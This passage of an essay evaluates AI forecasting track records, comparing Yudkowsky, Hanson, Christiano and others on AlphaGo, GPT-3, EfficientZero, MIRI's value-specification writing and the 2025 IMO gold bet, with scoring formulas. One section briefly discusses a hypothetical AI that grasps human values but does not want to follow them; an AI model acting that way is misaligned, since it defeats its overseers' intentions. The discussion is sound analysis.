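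How predictions enter a database also matters. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that people are more likely to publish short timelines than long ones. It estimates that the first effect shifts the median prediction by about two decades and the second by less than one. For example, most researchers who answered a survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The survey had about ten times as many respondents as there are known individual forecasters from before 1980, but the database apparently counts it as one prediction.

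Forecasters may be predicting different events, which a table of their dates doesn't show. AI Impacts cites two researchers who explained their answers at length in interviews. Pei Wang meant a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, regardless of what it can do, while Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do about 80% of human jobs.

### What contemporaries expected

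Several people who knew the same facts as Yudkowsky gave dates. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged. His distribution for human-level AI peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, assuming no nuclear war or similar disaster. Kurzweil was still predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts look impressive now that the Metaculus estimate for general AI is April 2030. But Legg's date was only 17 years ahead in 2011, within the range that more than a third of forecasters favoured, so some people were bound to name years close to his. Still, both men kept their dates fixed, while anyone who always says "twenty years" has to give a later date each year. That makes their forecasts better evidence of a working model than a constant "twenty years" would be.

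Hanson expected the wait to be centuries longer, based on his survey of researchers. His sample was a problem because he had asked about only some fields. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with Yudkowsky, noted in a LessWrong discussion around 2013 that nobody had yet asked researchers in the fields making the most progress.

In the same discussion, Shulman put his own median for roughly human-level AI near the end of the century. He reasoned that progress in games, speech and vision was not getting faster and that hardware improvements would probably slow. He called the estimate unstable, and several he had given averaged 2083. Yudkowsky was astonished, because he had assumed that their colleagues roughly agreed on an earlier date. He said that if AI did not arrive until 2120, he would have to conclude, among other things, that Moore's law had nearly stopped within ten or twenty years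 of 2013 and that machine learning had either reached a plateau or never become general.

This exchange is probably the best evidence in Yudkowsky's favour from the period. He disagreed with a well-informed rival, and events since have moved towards his view. But Legg gave a median and Yudkowsky didn't, so Legg has the stronger claim to credit for expecting AI early. Yudkowsky's record looks good compared with Hanson's and Shulman's, but less remarkable once Legg and Kurzweil are included.

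### Drawing a fair sample

A reviewer should choose the source and period of the predictions before looking at any outcomes. "Every bet in the registry that closed by 2017" and "every forecast in the 2008 chapter" are both defensible samples. Yudkowsky has two losses and no wins in the first, and a partial success and much that is undecided in the second, so a reviewer who picks between them after reading both is picking the verdict. In 2008, before the Large Hadron Collider produced results, an essay in the particle-physics magazine Symmetry asked physicists for forecasts clear enough to score. Its writer expected prominent theorists to boast afterwards about whichever results had favored them.

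The sample should also include abstentions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that Garfinkel's method favours people who are quieter and say fewer useful things. The remedy is to start from a list of questions and record who answered each one. For example, Legg predicted when human-level AI would arrive, while Yudkowsky said that nobody knew which decade it would be. Legg should score better than Yudkowsky if it arrives around 2030 and worse if it arrives in 2080. Abstainers can be scored as if they had spread their probability evenly over the plausible answers, so that they get neither the reward for being right nor the penalty for being confidently wrong.

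A reviewer should use the same rules to choose predictions from rival forecasters. Garfinkel mentions Hanson's praise for Cyc in a footnote, but did not search Hanson's early writing for failures as he searched Yudkowsky's. The bets registry includes Hanson's $3,000 bet, linked to the stock market, on whether ems or AI built from scratch will come to hold most of the computing power, but that bet is still open. A reviewer also has to decide whether to count people or statements. A database that lists Kurzweil several times and a whole survey once does neither consistently.

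Someone with no stake in the result should extract the claims. Armstrong and Sotala warn that advocates tend to broaden an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute and narrow their own until it is hard to refute. They recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. If that is impossible, they suggest asking whether the prediction would seem as convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. Nearly all readers would recognise Yudkowsky's prose, but an assistant could rewrite his claims and Hanson's in the same plain style before anyone grades them.

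Kurzweil's case shows how much a score can depend on who selects and grades the predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of five cases. Kurzweil had graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong extracted 172 predictions from the book and gave them to volunteers, who judged fewer than half true.

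Independent extractors make mistakes too, so they should publish the full list of claims, with the original wording and their coding of each. Grace could find the misread column only because the data were public. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) cited the discovery of the error as a reason for scientists to share their data.

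## Claims about who was surprised

Even a fair sample of old statements contains few probabilities. Usually nobody has said how likely a striking AI result was before it happened, and afterward people on both sides explain that it fits their forecasting model. Yudkowsky and his critics have argued in this way about AlphaGo, its successor AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3, and EfficientZero, a program that learns video games.

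### Go, with and without human games

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, drew lessons from how the program seemed to be playing an even game until it won. He wrote them after the second game and posted them during the third. He later added that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated them.

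He also said on Facebook that progress in Go had confirmed his predictions from the debate with Hanson. Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that small, secretive teams often make large improvements to single products, but that one innovation makes much less difference to a nation's economy, which combines the work of many teams. He compared a Go program to a single product and general AI to a nation, because general AI would have to do almost everything an economy needs. He asked for a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI program improve in bigger and more general jumps than other software. One reader offered the small example of a program that had recently beaten the champion at the board game Arimaa. Its developers had added about 400 rating points in a year, with a couple of changes worth about 80 points each and many worth much less.

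AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. DeepMind gave it no human games and no hand-designed features of the board. It learned only by playing against itself, passed the best humans within three days, and became the strongest version yet, with a simpler design than its predecessors. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and the program had improved, whereas on Hanson's model, as Yudkowsky understood it, the need for such knowledge keeps an AI from advancing quickly. DeepMind also had not needed components from a large market of specialised suppliers. And in two years Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond human ability, without the self-improvement that Yudkowsky's own argument relied on.

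In the same essay, Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He argued that reality "held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between him and Hanson. This argument can be sound, but it depends on what Hanson would have expected, and Yudkowsky was working from memory.

Hanson rejected this account of his position. He said that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed that broadly capable systems need complicated combinations of such tools, and he thought the discovery of another one was very little evidence against this. One reader objected that he was treating weak evidence as no evidence, because AlphaGo Zero's designers had improved it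 by removing complexity, and the objection seems right, at least for Go.

Hanson's reply also suggested a way to test whether broad ability needs complexity. He wrote that the best evidence would be the complexity of actual broad systems, and that people could study the strongest ones available until such systems reached human level. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said that a long run of rising capability without rising complexity would move them fairly strongly towards the opposite view.

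### GPT-3 and the missing prediction

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was mostly a single very large transformer, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. This counts against Hanson's expectation, though GPT-3 was well short of human level and developers have since added many refinements.

In a discussion with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He recalled arguing in his debate with Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and design cars anyway. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the debate book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find this argument. The nearest passage was a claim that nobody could easily build humanlike ability in one field, such as biological research, without building a mind that could also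 learn many others. This predicts that such a mind will have broad abilities, but not that its design will be simple.

Yudkowsky may have made the argument even though the search didn't find it, because the book prints only some of the original comments. But he can't get credit for the prediction unless someone finds it.

Putting Yudkowsky and Hanson on a single spectrum is also misleading. GPT-3's breadth and simple design fit Yudkowsky's model better, but its dependence on an enormous quantity of human writing and computation fits Hanson's better. Yudkowsky has said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity such systems need and how quickly they improve with more computing power. He can place GPT-3 beyond his own end of the spectrum only if he measures complexity and ignores the hardware.

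### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program reported days earlier to have learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI, because he believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into the earlier program MuZero.

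They first had to agree on the size of the jump. EfficientZero's reported scores were nearly three times as high as the previous best. Yudkowsky pointed out that a ratio of scores means little, and that it is more useful to ask how much more practice the older program would need to do as well. The writer Gwern guessed about four times as much. Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain would not be astonishing. He added that MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little practice. A small academic group held it with a program that predicted the game better but did not search ahead, and he thought that just combining its method with MuZero's would already have been a significant improvement.

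Yudkowsky thought Christiano's worldview had to "either defy or excuse" the result. Christiano replied that a fourfold jump becomes less likely as more people work on a problem, but never impossible. If DeepMind had already tried as hard as the new team and failed, he would have given the new team perhaps a 10–20% chance of big progress. He said Yudkowsky could not gain much by citing such isolated events, and would have to explain how he gave them more than 10% without taking probability from the boring results that make up the other 90%.

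Some invented numbers show why Christiano was right about this. Suppose he gives each of ten benchmarks a 10% chance of a big jump this year, and Yudkowsky gives each a 30% chance. One jump on its own favours Yudkowsky by three to one. But each benchmark that doesn't jump favours Christiano by nine to seven, so one jump and nine ordinary results together favour Christiano by about 3.2 to one. Three jumps out of ten would favour Yudkowsky by about 4.6 to one. Scoring the two forecasters on EfficientZero therefore requires counting the benchmarks that didn't jump as well.

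Yudkowsky reasonably replied that if Christiano's model predicted little about EfficientZero because the task was unprofitable, Christiano should not take credit for predicting smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks. Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, which is a weaker claim than his model of crowded and valuable fields.

Christiano also said that big applications of AI would seriously challenge his view if they came from clever insights in fields where few people worked. He would have been "for real surprised rather than 10% surprised" if the Atari method had turned out to be crucial for making robots work. Later readers can check a commitment like that without guessing how he felt in 2021.

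### Saying so beforehand

Shortly after EfficientZero came up, a wider dispute began over Yudkowsky's remark about who had been unprepared for AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano said that AlphaGo was very unsurprising to him and that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. But he thought it was hard to say who had been unprepared unless people stated predictions in advance, and he wanted to avoid a conversation five years later in which both sides again found support for their views in hindsight.

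Yudkowsky applied the same principle to Christiano, arguing that it was not enough for him to say in retrospect that GPT-3 had not surprised him. He thought Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 and went on to lead Anthropic, deserved some credit for clearly predicting it.

Christiano then said that over the next ten years he expected powerful systems to learn mostly by imitating human behaviour over short periods, followed by a much smaller amount of training on long-term results. He contrasted this with theorem proving working well. The prediction was partly right, since developers do still begin by training on human text, but by 2026 theorem proving also worked extremely well.

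### Barnett's check

Matthew Barnett, who wrote Metaculus's question about general AI, tried to test Yudkowsky's remark with data. Forecasters on the site tend to share Christiano's outlook, so if that outlook leaves people unprepared, their old forecasts should show it.

| Event | What Metaculus forecasters expected | Why it settles little |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | About 30% that a program would beat a top player in 2016, then 90% after news of AlphaGo's match with the professional Fan Hui; 64% that it would beat Lee Sedol | DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had hinted at a breakthrough by the time the question opened |
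| GPT-3 | More progress than actually occurred in 2019 on a test of predicting text; a great increase in the size of models | The text question had faulty wording, and it is unclear what would have counted as predicting GPT-3 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Over 80% for a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031 | AlphaFold 2 did not technically meet the question's strict definition |

Barnett concluded that the data were too sparse for many inferences. He thought AlphaFold 2 had probably surprised forecasters by arriving so early, which supports Yudkowsky a little. AlphaGo doesn't support Yudkowsky's view, because the crowd favoured it to beat Lee while Yudkowsky lost money betting against its progress. Nobody had collected comparison forecasts from people who shared Yudkowsky's outlook, so even a badly wrong Metaculus forecast would have given only one of the two probabilities a Bayes factor needs.

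### A dispute about what old texts meant

People can also disagree about what a forecaster predicted even when they have the text. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) examined older writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on whether AI would grasp human values. He agreed that MIRI's writers never expected a superintelligent AI to misunderstand people, but he read them as expecting that it would be hard to give a machine an explicit function that ranks outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would.

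Barnett cited Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had implied, because GPT-4 usually does what people mean and anyone can ask it which outcomes are bad.

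Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. He said the hard part was making an AI want to do what they would approve of. He added that anyone who found the opposite in his old work by "clever textual close reading" had reached a contradiction and should start again. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disclaimed that interpretation.

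Both of them can quote MIRI's 2017 technical agenda. It says that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals would still have to be deliberately built to pursue them, which is Yudkowsky's point. It also calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, though it says a machine might learn them from data.

One commenter suggested that a programmer could now specify human values in a very short message by telling the machine to ask GPT what is good. Another replied that an instruction to phone a stranger would be just as short and would not solve the problem either. Rob Bensinger doubted that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that computers would master language years before superintelligence, he would have said this solved a major part of the problem.

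The claim about timing is the easiest to test against evidence. A critic argued that Yudkowsky had expected AI to understand human concepts only slightly before superintelligence, if not after it. Barnett also quotes one of Yudkowsky's allies, who admitted that neither of them had predicted such good language ability so early, for example before AI could match humans at general science. GPT-4 therefore counts against MIRI's expectations about the order of events, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a far more powerful AI would care about human values.

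### Why advance prediction earns more credit

These complaints depend on the idea that a model deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining it afterwards, which philosophers call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) covers nearly two centuries of argument about this question. John Stuart Mill thought that fulfilled predictions mainly impressed the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that the credit belongs to that reason.

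Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the apparently random results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust only the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so a reliable method is a far better explanation, even if such methods are extraordinarily rare. Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. Her theory's fit with a result is evidence that she aims well only if she did not design the theory to fit that result.

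Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the danger of accommodation to overfitting, which means building the accidents of the data into a theory along with the real pattern. A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through every known point and miss the next one badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a correction, which scores a model M as

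log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

where L(M) is the version of the model that fits best and k is the number of adjustable parameters. If two models have scores of this kind, it no longer matters who predicted and who accommodated. Where nobody can calculate the scores, successful prediction is useful indirect evidence that a theory is not overfitted. Forecasting models of AI are mostly prose, and nobody knows the value of k for "intelligence is mostly architecture".

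Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that the support evidence gives a theory depends on whether the theorist needed that evidence to settle something the theory had left open, and that whether the theory or the evidence came first does not matter in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, physicists can use the bands of light and dark from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands then support the wave theory with that wavelength only if there is independent evidence for the wave theory.

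Yudkowsky's use of GPT-3 looks similar. His claim that architecture matters most did not specify how complicated a general architecture has to be. He guessed, then revised the guess when the systems turned out simpler than he expected. GPT-3 strongly supports the revised model only if there is other evidence for the original claim. Later results that follow from the revised model without another adjustment would be stronger evidence for it.

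Accommodating known data may have one advantage over predicting new data. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that people are less likely to have manipulated data that came before the theory. Forecasters who judge their own predictions are similarly tempted to count a borderline event as a hit.

Clark Glymour also described a technical difficulty with crediting a model for something everyone already knows. Evidence e supports a hypothesis h if P(h | e) is greater than P(h). But once we are certain of e, its probability is 1 and the two quantities are equal, so known facts could never support anything. Colin Howson answered that we should use the probabilities we would have had if we did not know e. Imagining a reader who has only the 2008 debate is an informal way of doing this. It is hard to do well because a reviewer must forget GPT-3 and everything they came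 to believe because of it.

### How side assumptions absorb a failure

The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, observed that a theory yields predictions only in combination with side assumptions. When a prediction fails, its author can blame an assumption and keep the theory. Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky each did something like this:

- Hanson kept his view that broad ability needs complexity by classing AlphaGo Zero as a narrow tool.
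- Christiano kept his view that progress is gradual by arguing that few people had tried hard to learn Atari games from so little practice.
- Yudkowsky kept his view that algorithms matter most by blaming the heavy use of computing power on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers".

Such moves can be legitimate. Imre Lakatos held that scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, so long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of those predictions come true. An example of a bad change comes from the old theory that burning substances give off phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, the theory's defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

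Christiano's assumption does best by Lakatos's standard because he said what would count against it. Hanson's assumption implied that the strongest broad systems would be complicated, and GPT-3 is evidence against that. Yudkowsky's assumption is harder to test, since nobody can rerun the past decade with smarter researchers. He will have a much better case if AI systems take over the research and match today's models with a tiny fraction of the hardware.

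### Hanson's rule

Hanson proposed a way to avoid many of these arguments. *Test Near, Apply Far* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises Hanson's post of 3 December 2008 as advice to avoid inventing abstractions that apply only to distant things, and to make sure the ones you endorse "pay their rent here, or at least nearby". Hanson reasoned that people can't tell a real retrodiction from a story fitted to the facts, so they should rely on ideas that have already predicted something. He preferred the economics of growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. The *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* quotes similar advice he gave later, to "vet your abstractions more", which he calls his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

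Yudkowsky thought that nothing in the past was similar enough to machine intelligence for analogy to be useful. *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes Hanson's complaint that this left only causal modelling, when there are many other ways to reason with abstractions. Yudkowsky also asked Hanson how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions testable before humans existed. Hanson answered that it was very hard to say, and that some hypothetical observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". This concession is serious because machine intelligence might be another case in which the available abstractions are not enough.

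*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* endorses the rule partly because Yudkowsky's failed predictions about computing power relied on untested inferences from human evolution and skull size. The rule is a good guide to how much confidence an idea has earned, but not to how widely a successful idea applies. Hanson's generalisations about software came from real experience but still led him to underrate what one simple design could do. The rule doesn't favour economists in particular, since by 2020 it also gave people grounds to trust the reasoning that had led Amodei to expect GPT-3.

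An untested abstraction may still be true, so rejecting it completely would be a mistake. A more moderate version of the rule would be to give the abstraction little weight at first and ask its author what it implies about next year.

### A test for claims of vindication

An event is strong evidence for a model over its rival if a person with only the model's earlier text could have derived the outcome and a person with only the rival's text would have ruled it out. If neither is true, the event is very little evidence, however well it fits the model. The answers can differ between features of the same event, as they do for GPT-3, so a reader should name the feature in question before judging whether the event vindicates a model.

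**AlphaGo Zero.** A reader of Yudkowsky's half of the debate could have expected a well-designed program to do without human knowledge in some domain, but not specifically in Go or by 2017. Hanson stressed small insights but also allowed for products that depend on a few crucial choices (pp. 10 and 13). A reader of Hanson would have been somewhat surprised by the program but could not have ruled it out, so Yudkowsky deserves modest credit.

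Nobody could have deduced GPT-3's simple design from Yudkowsky's text, but the design would have surprised a reader of Hanson more. Hanson's text was the better guide to GPT-3's reliance on human writing and vast computing power. Yudkowsky gains a little on the design and loses more on the other two features.

**EfficientZero.** Yudkowsky's model did not imply it, and Christiano's did not exclude it, so it barely separates them.

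**GPT-4 and human values.** A reader of MIRI's work would probably not have expected a chatbot like GPT-4, which usually does what people mean, to exist long before superintelligence. An author's later explanation may correct a careless reading, but it cannot change what a reader would have expected at the time.

The test needs readers who don't know the outcome, and GPT-3 is now too well known for that. A reviewer could use obscure results instead. Each reader would get one debater's text and several pairs of outcomes, one real and one invented, from parts of AI the reader knew nothing about, and would have to pick the real outcome in each pair. If people with Yudkowsky's text picked correctly more often than people with Hanson's, that would be better evidence than either man's memory of having been less surprised.

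## Scoring with probabilities

When forecasters state probabilities, anyone, supporter or critic, can calculate their scores and get the same result, without guessing how surprised the forecasters would have been. Christiano and Yudkowsky published one pair of probabilities that can be scored this way, in their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For the 2008 debate, readers have to supply the probabilities themselves, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose.

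### The formulas

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to "yes", and let o be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject.

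The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log₂ p if the answer is yes, and log₂ (1 − p) if it is no

Here, higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 50% probability scores −1 bit, one who gave it 25% scores −2, and each further halving of the probability lowers the score by another bit.

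Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they say what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is q but announces p. Their expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The announced probability p affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. The expected logarithmic score, q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − p), rises as p increases towards q and falls after that, so the forecaster again does best by announcing an honest probability.

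Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a judge penalized forecasters by the distance between p and o, without squaring it. Someone who believed the chance was 16% would expect a penalty of 0.27 for saying 16% but only 0.16 for saying zero, so they would have a reason to exaggerate.

The Bayes factor compares two models on the same outcome:

P(outcome | model A) / P(outcome | model B)

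A reader multiplies their earlier odds of A against B by the probability A gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability B gave it. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is A's logarithmic score minus B's, so a ratio of 2 is one bit and a ratio of 4 is two bits. For several independent questions, the reader multiplies the ratios or adds the bits. If the questions are related, each model's probability for a question must take into account the answers to the earlier ones.

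### A person or a pair of models

The average Brier score over many questions is usually better than the logarithmic score for grading a person. If a forecaster carelessly puts 0% on something that then happens, the Brier penalty is one point on that question, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite and nothing they get right afterwards can make up for it. That seems too harsh on somebody who may have misread the question. A Brier average is only meaningful when compared with other people's averages on the same questions, because anyone can score well by answering easy ones.

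The Bayes factor is the right tool for comparing two models. An infinite penalty is appropriate when a model really implied that an event was impossible and the event occurred, because the model is then false.

The Brier score can be badly misleading when used to compare models of AI progress. Suppose one model gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.1%, and the event happened. The evidence favours the first model by ten to one, but the Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, a difference of only 0.018. If the models had instead given the event 60% and 50%, their scores would differ by 0.09, five times as much, although the evidence would favour the first model by only 1.2 to one. This is a serious defect because disputes about AI often concern events that most people think unlikely.

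The Bayes factor shows which of two forecasts was better, but not whether either was good.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who staked reputation rather than money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest it entered. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it "at least 16%".

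Christiano's probability changed within a week, without any news about AI. In a later comment, reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that he had first made a snap judgement that 2025 was out of reach, then said 4%, and then went up to 8% after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. If he had stopped at 4%, the same gold medal would have favoured Yudkowsky by four to one instead of two to one, and the extra factor of two would have come from Christiano's not having looked at the problems.

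He kept the 4% for a harder feat, solving the most difficult problem of a contest. To avoid arguments, he specified in advance that this would be problem 6 unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, it would be problem 3.

"At least 16%" is hard to score because it might mean 16% or 60%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if AI succeeded, so he asked him to name a higher figure beforehand, which would also make him lose more if AI failed. A forecast of one in three, for example, would have gained Yudkowsky a factor of about 4.2 if AI won a gold medal and lost him a factor of about 1.4 otherwise. Christiano emailed him, and afterwards treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

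They never quite settled the deadline either. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before the contest. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, which would have reduced the factor from 2 to 1.6.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano also wrote down how he would judge an AI's result. The AI would get no partial credit and would have to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to submit only one. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. If the grading was seriously in doubt, he would settle the question at his own probability that the answers deserved gold, such as "70% yes".

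### The gold medal

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the company's systems scored 28 points, one short of the gold threshold. They took up to three days on some problems, so even with another point they would have exceeded Christiano's time limit.

OpenAI announced a gold-level result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model kept to the time limit and that the contest's coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's work.

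The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about such comparisons. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes his list of changes that could lift a team of students from below bronze to reliable gold. They include more time, rewritten questions, and a leader who submits only the best of six attempts. Tao declined to comment on any result whose methods had not been made public beforehand. His point is good, and Christiano's rules had dealt with several items on his list. Christiano accepted the result, and Manifold's market on the bet settled as "yes".

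The prediction about the hardest problem turned out in Christiano's favour, though in 2024 this depended on his rule for choosing which problem counted as hardest. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five of that year's contestants solved. But because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, and neither company's model solved it. Christiano's Brier score on that forecast is therefore 0.0016. Yudkowsky never gave a number, so there is no Bayes factor between them. Against a rival who had said 20%, Christiano would have had a Bayes factor of 1.2 in his favour.

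A market with different terms favored the opposite answer. The real-money market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* asked whether any AI would win gold, but it named two AI competitions as the source for settling the question. Traders were still paying 99.9 cents on the dollar for "No" after the two companies' announcements, presumably because neither competition had declared a winner.

### What the result was worth

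Christiano's Brier score for the gold medal is 0.92², or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky's is 0.84², or about 0.71. Their base-2 logarithmic scores are −3.64 and −2.64. The Bayes factor is 16/8, so the outcome favours Yudkowsky by two to one, or one bit. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 92/84, favouring Christiano by about 1.1 to one, or an eighth of a bit.

Yudkowsky won the comparison, but his score was much worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%. This doesn't prove that he was badly calibrated, because events that people correctly give a 16% chance happen about one time in six. It doesn't prove that Christiano was badly calibrated either. He had said before the contest that public progress in mathematics was already near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

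Christiano at first wrote that an observer who had given the two men equal weight should, after this one bit of evidence, give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought this far too strong and proposed a factor of 1.05, or 1.005 in Christiano's favour if AI failed. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while the interesting question is whose model is right. If typical believers in Yudkowsky's model would have said 12% and typical believers in Christiano's would have said 11%, a gold medal favours Yudkowsky's model by only 1.09 to one, even though it favours his personal forecast by two to one.

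But Christiano had also said in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than a smooth increase in scale does. That change takes the odds from three to seven up to even, a factor of 2.3, so he thought gold was more than twice as likely in a world headed for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. This is a large update from a question he also described as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He seems to have given the result more theoretical importance than the commenter did.

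The gold medal also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Five of the 2025 problems were easy or medium, and the sixth was very hard. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems at or below that level of difficulty. The five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, so the article concludes that the medal was little evidence of new abilities, apart from greater reliability. The factor of two still holds, because both men were forecasting four contests of unknown difficulty and had to allow for a favorable one. Christiano did allow for this, since he thought a machine that could do only the more mechanical kinds of problem would still get gold in 10–20% of years.

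### Other forecasts of the same event

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives both groups' probabilities for the Olympiad gold. The table lists these probabilities beside the forecasts from November 2021.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
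|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | −5.4 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% | 0.85 | −3.6 |
| Metaculus, 2021 | 8% | 0.85 | −3.6 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | −3.5 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | −2.6 |

The outcome favours Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about seven to one and Christiano over them by 3.5 to one, so it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by only about two to one. The terms were not identical, since the Metaculus question was about a prize that also required the developers to publish their system. The tournament's forecasters also had some months of extra news, which should have helped them, so the superforecasters' number looks worse.

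Some forecasters were more optimistic than Yudkowsky. A reader of Christiano's post put the chance at 30%, a forecast that beats Yudkowsky's by 1.9 to one. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, another forecaster took the "yes" side at even odds in early 2023, which implies a probability of at least 50%. But Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely".

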